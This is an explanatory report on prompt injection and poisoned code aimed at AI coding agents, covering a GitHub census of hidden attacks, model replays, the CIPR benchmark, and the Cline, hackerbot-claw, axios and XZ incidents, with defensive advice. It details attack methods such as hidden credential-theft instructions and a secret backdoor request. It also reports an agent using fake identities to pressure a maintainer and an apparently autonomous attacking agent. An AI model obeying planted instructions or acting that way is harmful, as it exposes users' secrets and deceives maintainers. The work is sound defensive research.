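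| PackHallu (Wang and colleagues) | Agents, in a simulation | Instruction files, a package | No |

The repository in Mitiga's account, the one partial exception, would probably have been missed as well. The attackers shared it by private invitation, so it is unlikely to have appeared in a public listing.

A random sample is also a poor guide to the repositories people visit. Most new repositories never get an outside visitor, while attackers work to bring people to theirs. Repositories with fake-star campaigns were a tiny fraction of all GitHub repositories, but in July 2024 they were one in six of those that received at least 50 stars. Not all of them were malicious, and GitHub may have since improved its defences. Even so, a developer choosing among new projects that seemed to be attracting interest faced a much higher risk than a random sample would have suggested.

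The scan does support the narrower claim that very few new repositories have hidden attacks on agents in their READMEs. This is somewhat reassuring when an agent only reads the READMEs of thousands of randomly chosen new repositories, but much less so when a developer got the link from a recruiter she has never met and is about to let her agent run the code.

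## How often are such attacks tried, and how often do they work?

Attacks hidden in issues and pull requests are rare. In the largest count so far, Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items. When they replayed those attacks on five recent models, four obeyed none of them. Malicious code already in a repository works far more often, because the user's own request can lead the agent to run it. When Zhu and colleagues asked Codex to run a poisoned project's tests, it leaked a secret in nearly half the runs.

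Averages like these are a poor guide to the damage a single successful attack can do. In February 2026, someone stole the credential that Cline, an open-source coding agent, used to publish its releases. The thief probably got in through an issue that the project's own AI agent read.

### Counting hidden attacks

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all. They added roughly 47.6 million earlier items and comments from GH Archive, a public but far from complete record of GitHub activity.

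They first searched one month of this material for 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they excluded the output of AI tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match or people reporting and discussing attacks. So they searched for hidden text instead.

| Stage | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
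| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from a project's own template | 5,251 |
| Aimed at AI, according to human reviewers | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The template check removed more than half of what the models had kept. Many projects give contributors a template to fill in, with guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new issue or pull request. Without the check, the researchers would have blamed thousands of contributors for text that the projects had written.

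Human review mattered even more for the attacks. The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but only 32 were. Reviewers found another 11 attacks among items the model had put in a different category. A project that relied on a similar classifier to warn its maintainers would get about 30 false alarms for each real attack and miss about a quarter of the attacks.

The researchers counted hidden text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. They excluded owners' tests of their own agents and harmless probes clearly labelled as tests. They included six items that would have sent data to services security researchers often use to prove an exploit works, because those services can also receive real secrets. Some of the 43 may therefore come from people hoping for a bug bounty.

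### What the attackers wanted

Theft was the most common goal. In 19 of the 43 attacks, the hidden text contained instructions to reveal credentials or other details of the machine the agent was running on. Another 16 tried to use the agent for some other task, and eight tried to get a false verdict from it, for example by making it apply a label or let an issue through a security check.

One account skews these figures. In June it filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on it to star all the account's projects, follow the account and copy the repository first. Excluding those eleven issues, which were more a nuisance than a threat, leaves 32 attacks. Of these, 19 aimed at theft, and 24 addressed a particular agent run by the project, usually the one that sorts new issues.

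One of the side jobs was to add a small backdoor to a Discord game bot. The bot filed players' feature requests as GitHub issues, and its owner had a coding agent implement them. One player asked for a new command that would also secretly award that player a million points whenever anyone used it. The player told the agent to keep this secret during review and suggested ways to disguise the name. Only game points were at stake, but Trail of Bits had used the same approach to get a backdoor into a web application.

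Nine of the 43 attacks named the agent's actual tools or the fields in its output, so the attackers must have read the project's workflow files. In a repository for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, three issues imitated official instructions and told the sorting agent to change the labels on a different pull request and hide the change.

Nineteen attacks were on projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Gemini CLI's repository received four between March and August 2026. One in 3.3 million is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any given project, because the figure includes millions of items in repositories that have no agent to attack. Maintainers of a well-known project whose agent answers strangers should expect repeated attempts.

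On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Eight had disappeared, including the seven bait issues, which the account itself had deleted. Only one of the targeted projects, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent that searches old issues for a similar bug months later can still read the attacker's instructions.

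There is no sign yet that such attacks are becoming more common. The complete part of the data contains 15 attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September. Eleven of the June attacks were the bait issues.

### Why the real number is higher

Nakibly and Babo describe their counts as lower bounds, mainly because they looked only for hidden text. Their census omits instructions written in plain view in an issue's title or description. It also omits instructions in source code, commit messages and instruction files, although instruction files were the most effective place for them in the tests by Isbarov and colleagues.

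The researchers also searched issues, pull requests and comments only for text hidden in HTML comments. They justify this with their results from READMEs, where nearly all the hidden text for agents was in HTML comments. But maintainers write READMEs, and most of that text was not an attack. An outsider who expects a platform to remove HTML comments has a reason to hide text another way, as Trail of Bits did when it attacked Copilot.

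Coverage was also uneven. In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues that the researchers collected directly, and it was their only source for comments. It also lacks the text of pull requests from after 9 October 2025, so that text is missing for the nearly eight months before the researchers began their own collection. Reviewers saw only what both models had passed on, so they couldn't catch attacks that either model missed.

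Nobody knows how much these gaps matter. Visible attacks could be several times as common as hidden ones, or they could be rarer because maintainers may notice and delete them.

### What the other hidden text is for

The remaining 2,238 findings are text that people wrote for AI agents without meaning any harm. In 345 of them, the text restricts what an agent may do or tells it to identify itself. For instance, the OpenHands projects tell agents not to fill in the part of a pull request where a person vouches for the testing. A few projects set traps, such as a request that any automated agent add three robot emojis to the pull request's title.

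Another 374 steer what an agent writes. Many of these configure a team's AI reviewer, and 43 just ask for the review in Japanese. Some give the agent entire plans that human reviewers won't see.

The largest group, 1,519 findings, comes from projects coordinating their own agents. In one project, before working on an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The agent that posted first takes the issue. The rate of such messages in new issues and pull requests rose fivefold between June and September.

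These markers are ordinary text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. If the agent or script that reads such a marker doesn't verify who posted it, an outsider could approve their own change by copying the format.

So far this is only a possibility. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the programs that read the markers check who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a marker a project really used. Most of the projects are also tiny, with a median of one star. But the practice makes hidden instructions normal in places where outsiders can write, which will make a forged one harder to spot.

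### Replaying the attacks on newer models

Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five models. Each model got the item's title and raw text, and a short description of its job, such as labelling new issues. It also got four imitation tools, for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The tools did nothing, but the researchers recorded which ones the model tried to use and how.

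They then repeated each test without the HTML comments. If the model took the same action both times, they attributed it to the legitimate task, not the attack.

| Model | Obeyed the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
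| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight attacks, one of them only in part. It obeyed four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. That makes sense, because an agent whose job is to apply labels has little reason to suspect text about which label to apply. Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort issues. A maintainer choosing a model to read every new issue will probably want a small, cheap one, so Luna's result may be more relevant to real projects than those of the other four models, which obeyed none of the attacks.

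The zeros aren't all equally good results either. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 tests, which stopped the attack but also left the issue unsorted. It gave no answer in six tests even after the researchers removed the hidden text, so something in the visible text must have caused this. An outsider who can't take over such an agent might still stop it from handling an issue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave no answer in 16 tests, but it pointed out the attack in 24. Haiku often pointed out the attack and still did the legitimate task, which is what a maintainer would want.

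Each model answered each item once. None of the 43 attempts succeeded, but the true success rate for these attacks could still be as high as about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. For Luna, the range at the same confidence level is roughly 10% to 33%. The researchers judged multi-step attacks by their first step alone, and used short prompts that only approximated the real projects' prompts.

The attackers had also written their attacks as much as a year earlier, for whatever model the project was using then, and couldn't revise them after a failure. The replay therefore measures how dangerous these older attacks are to current models, not what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the current model.

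### Asking an agent to run poisoned code

The CIPR benchmark ("Coding In Poisoned Repos") covers the other main route, malicious code. Zhu and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 poisoned repositories, counting thefts and recording how often the agent warned the user.

| Task | Secret stolen | User warned | Where the planted code was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | Test file |
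| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | Build configuration |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | Test file |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | Test file |

Codex warned the user only 11.3% of the time after reading the poisoned test file, compared with 35.7% for a poisoned build file.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the task, arguing that an agent running tests treats their support files as tools to use rather than as something to check. They may well be right, but they changed the task and the poisoned file together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Codex also gave hardly any warnings when it was fixing bugs or adding features, and in those tasks the planted code was again in a test file. Models may be less likely to flag malicious code in test files, whatever the task. Testing this would take runs in which the agent sets up a project with a poisoned test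 file, or runs the tests with a poisoned build file.

When fixing bugs or adding features, the agent often edited the code without running the poisoned file, so the attack never started. The lower theft rates for these tasks therefore don't show that the agent was more careful.

### Why security rules and short prompts helped so little

In a third of the runs, Codex had a set of ordinary instruction files, and in another third it had the same files plus written security rules, such as not executing unverified code and asking before making network requests. With the rules, warnings rose from 10.1% to 14.8% of runs, but thefts fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

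One reason is that the warnings often came too late. The rules may also have made Codex look harder at files it already considered worth checking. Averaged over the different wordings of the request, warnings during setup rose from 31% to 43% and thefts fell from 26% to 19%. When the task was running tests, warnings rose only from 8% to 12%, and thefts fell from 49% to 43%. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so the results suggest where rules might help but don't establish it.

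The wording of the request made a small difference. Zhu and colleagues collected 635 real prompts from social media, grouped them by style and rewrote their four tasks in each style. Very short, indirect requests led to theft in 20.5% of runs, compared with 25.8% for a plain, complete request.

The paper gives two contradictory explanations for this. It suggests when presenting the results that a vague request makes the agent explore more thoroughly and so discover the poisoned files, but argues in the case study that a vague request makes the agent do less. On one firmware project, a short request led to 37 tool calls and two test commands, while the full request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, one of which reached the planted code.

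The second explanation fits the data better. If short requests led to more discoveries, Codex should have read the poisoned file more often and given more warnings, but it did neither. It also completed fewer tasks. Vaguer requests seem safer only because the agent leaves more work undone, so a developer would gain nothing by writing them.

The comparison between agents has the same problem. Without any instruction files, the theft rate across all tasks was 22.6% for Codex with GPT-5.4, 7.7% for the same model in another agent called OpenCode, and 6.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Zhu and colleagues call Claude Code the most resistant, but in their records it completed none of its 610 tasks, which suggests a fault in the setup or the scoring. They also give two different completion rates for the same Codex runs, 64.3% and 36.8%. Until these problems are resolved, the low rates for the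 other agents are weak evidence that those agents are safer.

### Why the two experiments give such different rates

The replay and CIPR used different models, but the main difference is in what the attack required.

Training models to refuse planted instructions should lower the success rate much more in the replay than in CIPR. In the replay, the attacker's request was separate from the user's task. An agent told to label an issue could ignore an instruction to print its credentials and still do its job, and a model can learn to treat any such request as suspicious. In CIPR, the user asked the agent to run the tests, and the theft happened as a side effect, so an agent that did exactly what the user wanted lost the secret.

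Nobody has yet measured how often agents meet poisoned code in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues poisoned every repository they used, and the replay contained only attacks and their controls, so neither rate is the chance that an agent exploring a real codebase will suffer an attack. Multiplying either rate by one in 3.3 million wouldn't give that chance, because the census counted issues and comments, not repositories or agent sessions.

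### The unauthorised Cline release

The weakness in Cline's repository combined both routes, as planted text persuaded an agent to run the attacker's code. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the project added a workflow on 21 December 2025 in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

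In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan reports that the workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. He tested the weakness on a copy of the repository with his own API key. He worded the title like an error message, stating that Claude needed to install a helper tool first. The package address he gave contained Cline's name but could point to an imposter commit in a stranger's fork. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, and the installer ran the package's script before Claude could inspect it.

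This alone would have exposed only the project's Anthropic key. The workflow's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. The larger danger came from the cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded dependencies so that later jobs can reuse them. The sorting workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker running code in the sorting workflow could replace the cached files with tampered ones and wait for the nightly workflow to load them. The nightly workflow's publishing credentials could also publish Cline's regular releases.

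Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He got no useful reply, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens, because it didn't list the exposed one. The next day, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline answered that it had replaced them all.

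On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project that users hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. The company checked its releases and reported that nobody had tampered with its editor extensions or source code.

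The harm was slight because the attacker chose to add something harmless. The same token would have let them publish malware under Cline's name, and users would have had little reason to suspect an update from a project they trusted.

A prompt injection probably started the incident, but neither account proves it. Rizwan describes how an injection could have exposed the token but doesn't identify an issue that contained one. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, though he acknowledges this is unclear. The incident is still good evidence that the weakness was real and that someone stole the credential.

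Nakibly and Babo's census would also have missed an attack like Khan's, which was written in an issue's visible title. A serious incident of almost the same kind can therefore occur even when the count of hidden attacks is low.

### hackerbot-claw

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking other projects with pull requests. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, a security advisory for open-source maintainers, Robinson (2026) describes an autonomous campaign that scanned public repositories for insecure workflows and exploited them to run code and steal credentials.

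BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* dates the activity from the morning of 27 February to the evening of 28 February, a little over 37 hours. The targets included Microsoft and Datadog repositories and Aqua Security's widely used security scanner, Trivy.

Investigators disagree about how often the hackerbot-claw attacks worked. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) counts 14 pull requests against six projects and confirms that the attacker's code ran in three of them. Datadog Security Labs, whose company was a target, cites StepSecurity's finding that it ran in more than half. StepSecurity's own analysis, *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), reports that the attacker also stole a token with write access to one of GitHub's most popular repositories. Even the lower count is a high success rate for a day and a half of work, though the attacker presumably picked projects that looked vulnerable.

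Most of these attacks exploited workflows that ran a contributor's code, or that treated text such as a file name as part of a command, and didn't involve misleading an AI agent. Orca Security lists one exception, in which the attacker tried prompt injection against a project called ambient-code/platform. That project isn't among the three where Cohen confirms that code ran. In this small sample, attackers had more success exploiting ordinary workflow mistakes than targeting the model.

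The attacker, however, may have been an AI agent. The account described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and claimed to use Claude Opus 4.5, according to Pillar Security. BoostSecurity Labs reports that it found and attacked its victims using OpenClaw, the software that the unauthorised Cline release had installed, but this overlap is not evidence that the same person was responsible for both. An account's description of itself proves little, and Cohen calls this one "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Attackers may have concentrated on famous projects so far partly because studying a project's workflows takes effort. If agents can do this work, that effort will protect fewer projects.

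Trivy suffered the worst consequences. Aqua Security confirms that attackers exploited a mistake in Trivy's workflow configuration in late February and stole a privileged token. BoostSecurity Labs' *20 Days Later* links this to hackerbot-claw because Aqua's automated account created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw had used in its pull requests. The match suggests a connection but doesn't show who used the stolen access afterwards.

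Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but, like Cline, missed some. On 19 March, an attacker who still had access moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious commits and published a malicious version of the scanner itself. Projects that used those tags could end up running the attacker's code in their workflows, even if they had never accepted a pull request from a stranger.

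## How much does the source of code say about its safety?

The source of a piece of code or text changes the odds that it is hostile, sometimes by a lot, but can't prove whether it is. Nearly all the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on other people's projects came from accounts with no tie to the project. But strangers also file honest bug reports every day, so the lack of a tie is weak evidence on its own. Code from a trusted account isn't guaranteed to be safe either, since the malicious releases of axios in 2026 and XZ in 2024 both came from a maintainer's account.

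### How far a stranger's name should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it reads:

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of attacks that show the evidence, divided by the share of harmless items that show it. Evidence equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds that an item is an attack.

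GitHub labels each issue, pull request and comment with its author's tie to the project. A "contributor" is usually someone whose work the project has accepted before. Nakibly and Babo used these labels to sort the hidden text for AI agents that they found in their census:

| Author's tie to the project | Harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, member or collaborator | 1,413 | 6 |
| Contributor | 630 | 0 |
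| None | 66 | 29 |
| The project's own bot or app | 53 | 0 |
| No longer available | 76 | 8 |

Excluding the last row, the data include 35 attacks and 2,162 harmless texts, so the odds of an attack were about 1 to 62. Accounts with no tie to the project wrote 83% of the attacks but only 3% of the harmless texts. Attacks were therefore about 27 times as likely as harmless texts to come from such an account, which raises the odds of an attack to roughly 1 to 2.3, a probability of nearly one in three. A hidden message to an AI agent is very suspicious when it comes from a stranger, while one from a maintainer is almost certainly ordinary project business.

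Nakibly and Babo publish the counts but not this ratio. It is probably somewhat too high, because some of the labels date from November 2026, and by then an honest newcomer may have become a contributor.

The ratio is much lower for ordinary text, because strangers write so much of it. Of the 30 attacks that didn't come from the repository owner's account, 29 came from accounts with no tie to the repository and one from an account that no longer exists. If strangers also write half of a project's harmless issues, which is a guess, the ratio is about 2. Learning that a stranger wrote an issue would then raise the chance that the issue is an attack from one in 3.3 million to one in 1.7 million.

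An established tie is more informative than a missing one. None of those 29 attacks came from an account with a tie, but with so few cases the true share could be as high as 10% (at 95% confidence). If people with ties write the other half of the harmless issues, a tie lowers the odds of an attack at least fivefold.

However, the account that posts a text may not belong to the person who wrote it. When the Discord bot posted an issue relaying a player's request for a million secret points, an agent that checked only which account had posted it would have learned nothing about the player.

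### When a closer look is worth the cost

Odds alone don't tell a maintainer what to do, because looking more closely takes time. A simple rule is to check further when:

chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × loss if it succeeds > cost of checking

If the check would catch only half of all attacks, it is worth half as much, so the left side should be halved.

The following example is the author's own arithmetic, with an invented loss of $1 million. It uses the census average of one attack in 3.3 million items and the 19% success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model that obeyed any of the attacks in the replay:

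1/3,300,000 × 0.19 × $1,000,000 ≈ $0.06 per item

If a maintainer's time costs $60 an hour, six cents buys less than four seconds of it, so reading every issue for signs of an attack would be a waste.

But attackers prefer well-known projects. The first hidden attack on google-gemini/gemini-cli in the census was issue #21573, in March 2026. Three more followed, and the last of them was #28901, in August. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so the three further attacks came within 7,328 numbers, or about one in 2,400:

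1/2,443 × 0.19 × $1,000,000 ≈ $78 per item

The expected loss is more than a thousand times higher than before, although the model and the loss are the same. This would justify spending over an hour of a maintainer's time on each item, but no project could spare that much time for thousands of items. A project in this position would do better to reduce the loss, for example by keeping valuable credentials away from the agent.

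The $78 figure is very rough. It is based on only three attacks, so if attacks arrive at random, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 840 items to one in 11,800. That range alone means the expected loss could be anywhere from $16 to $230.

The count also starts and ends at an attack, which makes attacks look more frequent than they are. The usual correction is to count one fewer attack, which gives about $52. Two of the three attacks have consecutive numbers and the same date, so they may be one person's work. Treating them as a single attack would also give about $52. One of the three tried to forge a verdict instead of stealing anything, and a mislabelled issue would cost far less than a million dollars.

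On the other hand, the census undercounts attacks, which makes the estimate too low. The success rate of one small model in a simulation could be wrong in either direction. Still, the example shows that a global average can be wrong by a factor of hundreds for a project that attackers have specifically targeted.

### A model that has resisted every attack so far

The other four models in the replay obeyed none of the 43 attacks. Putting zero into the formula would make the expected loss zero, but 43 failures can't support that. If an attack's true chance of success is s, the chance of 43 failures in a row is (1 − s)^43. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

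s = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.067

So the 95% upper bound is about 7%. The earlier replay figure of about 8% is the top of a two-sided interval, which is a slightly stricter standard. With the gemini-cli rate and the same invented loss, 7% works out to a loss of up to about $27 per item. A stronger model very likely does better, but the replay is too small to prove it.

The 7% bound is slightly too low because it treats the 43 attacks as independent trials, when 11 of them were copies of one bait issue. Counting those 11 as a single trial leaves 33 trials and raises the bound to about 9%.

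### Account age, repository age and stars

Few of the attackers had new accounts. Of the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, only two came from accounts less than a month old, and the median account age was 2.8 years. A project that ignored all accounts under a month old would have stopped only those two attacks.

The account-age filter would also have turned away honest people who had just joined GitHub. The two attacks from new accounts are about 6% of all the attacks, so if 6% of honest issues also come from accounts that young, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the filter is no better than chance. Any bug-bounty hunters among the attackers would naturally use established accounts.

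The evidence on repository age is even weaker, because the scan of new READMEs was too small to show whether new repositories are safer or more dangerous than popular ones. A repository's age is more informative when it contradicts the project's claim to be old.

Stars are easy to buy, and even genuine ones can mislead. A popular repository has had many users who might have noticed malicious code, but its popularity also attracts people who want to plant text in its issues. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed, six had more than 10,000 stars. Twelve had fewer than ten, and most of these were personal projects or the bait account's own repositories. Because gemini-cli has 108,753 stars, an agent has good reason to trust its source code more than a stranger's, but also to be warier of its issues than of those in an obscure project.

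### Signed commits and merged changes

Signatures help expose commits that carry someone else's name. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* explains that developers can sign their commits so that others can be confident who made them. GitHub then marks those commits as verified.

A valid signature is evidence of who made a commit, but it doesn't show that the person meant well. It may not even identify the right person. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, GitHub automatically signs commits made through its website, so a thief who takes over a logged-in account can presumably produce verified commits. A missing signature means little, since many honest developers never sign anything. Signatures also don't help with issues, which contained 39 of the 43 attacks.

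Merged status is usually the best of these signals, because it means that someone with authority over the project accepted the change. The agent still has to confirm that the commit is on one of the project's own branches, because a commit from a fork can appear under the original repository's URL. A merge is weaker evidence of safety if the maintainer didn't read the change carefully, and it isn't evidence about a package that someone published separately from the repository.

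### The axios compromise

Many JavaScript programs use axios to make web requests. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it on npm, the JavaScript package registry, where they stayed for about three hours. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026), published the next day, confirms that the attacker used a primary maintainer's npm account.

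In *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, Solar Designer (2026) quotes the maintainer's account of how this happened. About two weeks earlier, someone posing as the founder of a real company had invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and presumably fake staff profiles. He then joined a video call that appeared to include several people. He saw a message that something on his system was out of date and installed the missing item, which was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere.

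An agent that checked the usual signals for the compromised axios package would have found an established project that 174,000 other packages depended on, and a release from the lead maintainer's account. Reading the source code wouldn't have helped much, because in the first malicious version it was identical to the previous release. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that the only meaningful change was a new dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose installation script downloaded a trojan. This dependency had a name similar to a legitimate package's, and nothing in axios used it.

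More detailed evidence about the release's origin could have exposed the attack. A GitHub workflow had published the previous version, 1.14.0, through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular workflow and records that it did so. Version 1.14.1 had no such record because the attacker published it directly from the maintainer's account. The account's email address had also changed between the two versions. The age of plain-crypto-js was also a very good clue in this case, because the package had first appeared on npm less than a day earlier.

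None of these clues is conclusive, since maintainers change their email addresses and sometimes publish by hand. The older 0.x line of axios still used a long-lived token instead of trusted publishing, so a missing record probably wouldn't have stood out in the second malicious release, 0.30.4. But an installer could easily have stopped to ask why a project had suddenly changed how it published.

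The attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete two issues a StepSecurity researcher had opened to report the compromise, though his third stayed up. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety when the person who controls the repository can delete them. A second maintainer couldn't lock the attacker out because the stolen account had higher permissions than his own, so he had to contact npm to get the malicious versions removed.

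### The patient contributor to XZ

In the XZ case, the attacker earned the project's trust over more than two years. XZ is a compression library that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch in October 2021 and went on to contribute useful work. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that the maintainer, Lasse Collin, was slow to handle changes, and pressed him to share control. Both identities were probably fake, as their email addresses appear almost nowhere else.

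Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly.

In February 2024 Jia Tan merged a backdoor hidden inside binary test files. The project's README had long said that such files had no better source code than the files themselves. The next day's release also contained a malicious script that was not in the repository. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run commands without logging in. Andres Freund discovered it in late March, before it had spread to most stable systems.

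Jia Tan would have looked trustworthy by every signal discussed so far. The account was created in January 2021 and had contributed more than 500 patches to several projects, according to Securelist, Kaspersky's security research site. The backdoor was a maintainer's merged change, and a signature would have confirmed only that Jia Tan had made it.

Bayes' rule helps explain why such a long record gave so little protection. Honest contributors and patient attackers both send harmless patches, so each new patch has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds between them. A long record mainly rules out attackers who are in a hurry, which is still useful because few attackers will work for two years to reach one project.

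Attackers may soon need less time to win a maintainer's trust. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing with some safety filters disabled created fake identities and used them to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. If agents learn to do this well, a contributor's long record and many supporters will both become weaker evidence that the code is safe, because they will be easier to fake.

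### What suspicion costs honest newcomers

Almost every stranger who contributes to a project is harmless. Even at the gemini-cli rate, there are about 2,400 harmless issues and pull requests for each hidden attack. A project that rejected everything from outsiders would lose many bug reports and fixes to stop one attack that would probably have failed anyway.

Milder precautions also have drawbacks. Since GitHub (2021) changed its rules, someone with write access has had to approve workflows on a first-time contributor's pull request, so a newcomer may have to wait for a busy volunteer to find out whether her change passes the tests. GitHub deletes runs that have waited for more than 30 days (GitHub, *Approving workflow runs from forks*), and some people will have lost interest by then.

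Checks that consider more than the author's status should burden fewer newcomers. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) began holding workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them. If GitHub identifies these runs accurately, the check shouldn't add any delay to an ordinary first contribution.

Turning newcomers away can also make a project less secure. XZ was vulnerable partly because Collin had too little help, and Jia Tan kept offering it. A long probation for outsiders might have made this worse, because it would probably drive away an honest volunteer with one bug to fix but not an attacker with a two-year plan.

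## What should agents and the people who deploy them do with such sources?

An agent should find out who wrote the material, read any code before running it, and tell the user about planted instructions without acting on them. It will sometimes fail at this, so the people who deploy it also need to limit the damage a failure can do. Their most useful step is to keep credentials and private data away from any agent that reads strangers' text or runs strangers' code.

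### Trying a week-old fork

Suppose a user reads that a fork of her CSV library is twice as fast and asks her agent to try it. The fork is a week old and its owner has no other projects.

The agent should first compare the fork with the original to separate the fork owner's additions from the maintainers' code. Suppose it finds three new commits: one rewrites the parser, one changes a file that runs before the tests, and one adds an AGENTS.md file. The agent then has to read only the 200 lines in those commits, rather than all 20,000 in the library.

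Reading these lines in a Git diff is safer than starting a session in the fork's folder. A session there could begin with a trust prompt that the user can't yet answer sensibly. The agent might also load AGENTS.md as guidance, whereas in the diff the file appears as part of what a stranger added.

The agent then reads everything new that the trial will execute, including installation scripts, the test setup file and any scripts they call. It also looks up any dependencies the fork has added.

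Suppose a user asks an agent whether a fork is faster, and the agent finds an instruction in AGENTS.md to run a benchmark script while logged in to her cloud account and upload the result to a public leaderboard. Running a benchmark fits her request, but using her cloud login and uploading the result don't. The agent should not run the script, and it should tell her where the instruction is, who added it and what the script would have sent. If it skipped the instruction silently, she might later run the same benchmark herself.

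Microsoft recommends writing such a rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives an agent. In the prompt, the deployer should list what the agent may read, such as issues, code changes and file contents, and state that all of it is data from untrusted authors and never an instruction. The deployer should also name the agent's one job and tell it to refuse anything else.

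This suits an agent that only labels issues, but taken literally, it would stop the CSV user's agent from installing anything, because the README's installation steps are also a stranger's text. A more practical rule for exploring code is that a repository's text can explain how to do what the user asked, but can't authorize a new goal, a new recipient for data or a new permission. Microsoft doesn't rely on the prompt alone either, and expects it to block only simple exploits.

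The agent should ask the user before it uses credentials, contacts an address the task doesn't need, changes files outside the project or publishes anything. It shouldn't ask about every command, because people stop reading prompts that appear too often. When it does ask, it should describe what the action would do, because a prompt like "Run the benchmark?" leaves out the only thing the user needs to consider.

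### Why careful reading is not enough

An agent may misjudge a malicious file even after reading it. Codex often ran poisoned files it had already read, and written security rules didn't significantly reduce thefts.

Even a perfect reader can't inspect code that a program hasn't fetched yet. In Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, a setup script fetched the harmful command from a DNS record when it ran. The three commits in the CSV fork could be harmless while a new dependency downloads a trojan. Reading everything a program might load would also take far longer than most users would accept for a quick trial.

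Careful conduct therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the loss from a successful attack depends on what the agent and its programs can access. Deployers control that loss more directly than any other factor in the decision rule for when to check further.

### Running the code where there is nothing to steal

For the CSV trial, the user could have the agent work in a container, a disposable, isolated environment on her computer. The container would have a copy of the fork but no access to her home folder, login keys or cloud account. She could allow connections to the package registry while the agent installs the dependencies, then turn the network off for the tests and the benchmark. If the test setup file tried to send her keys to a server, it would fail because the keys wouldn't be in the container and the network would be off.

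Tests that need a database or an outside service will fail unless she sets up a substitute. Isolation also protects her only during the trial. If she later adds the fork to her real project, its code will run with whatever access that project has.

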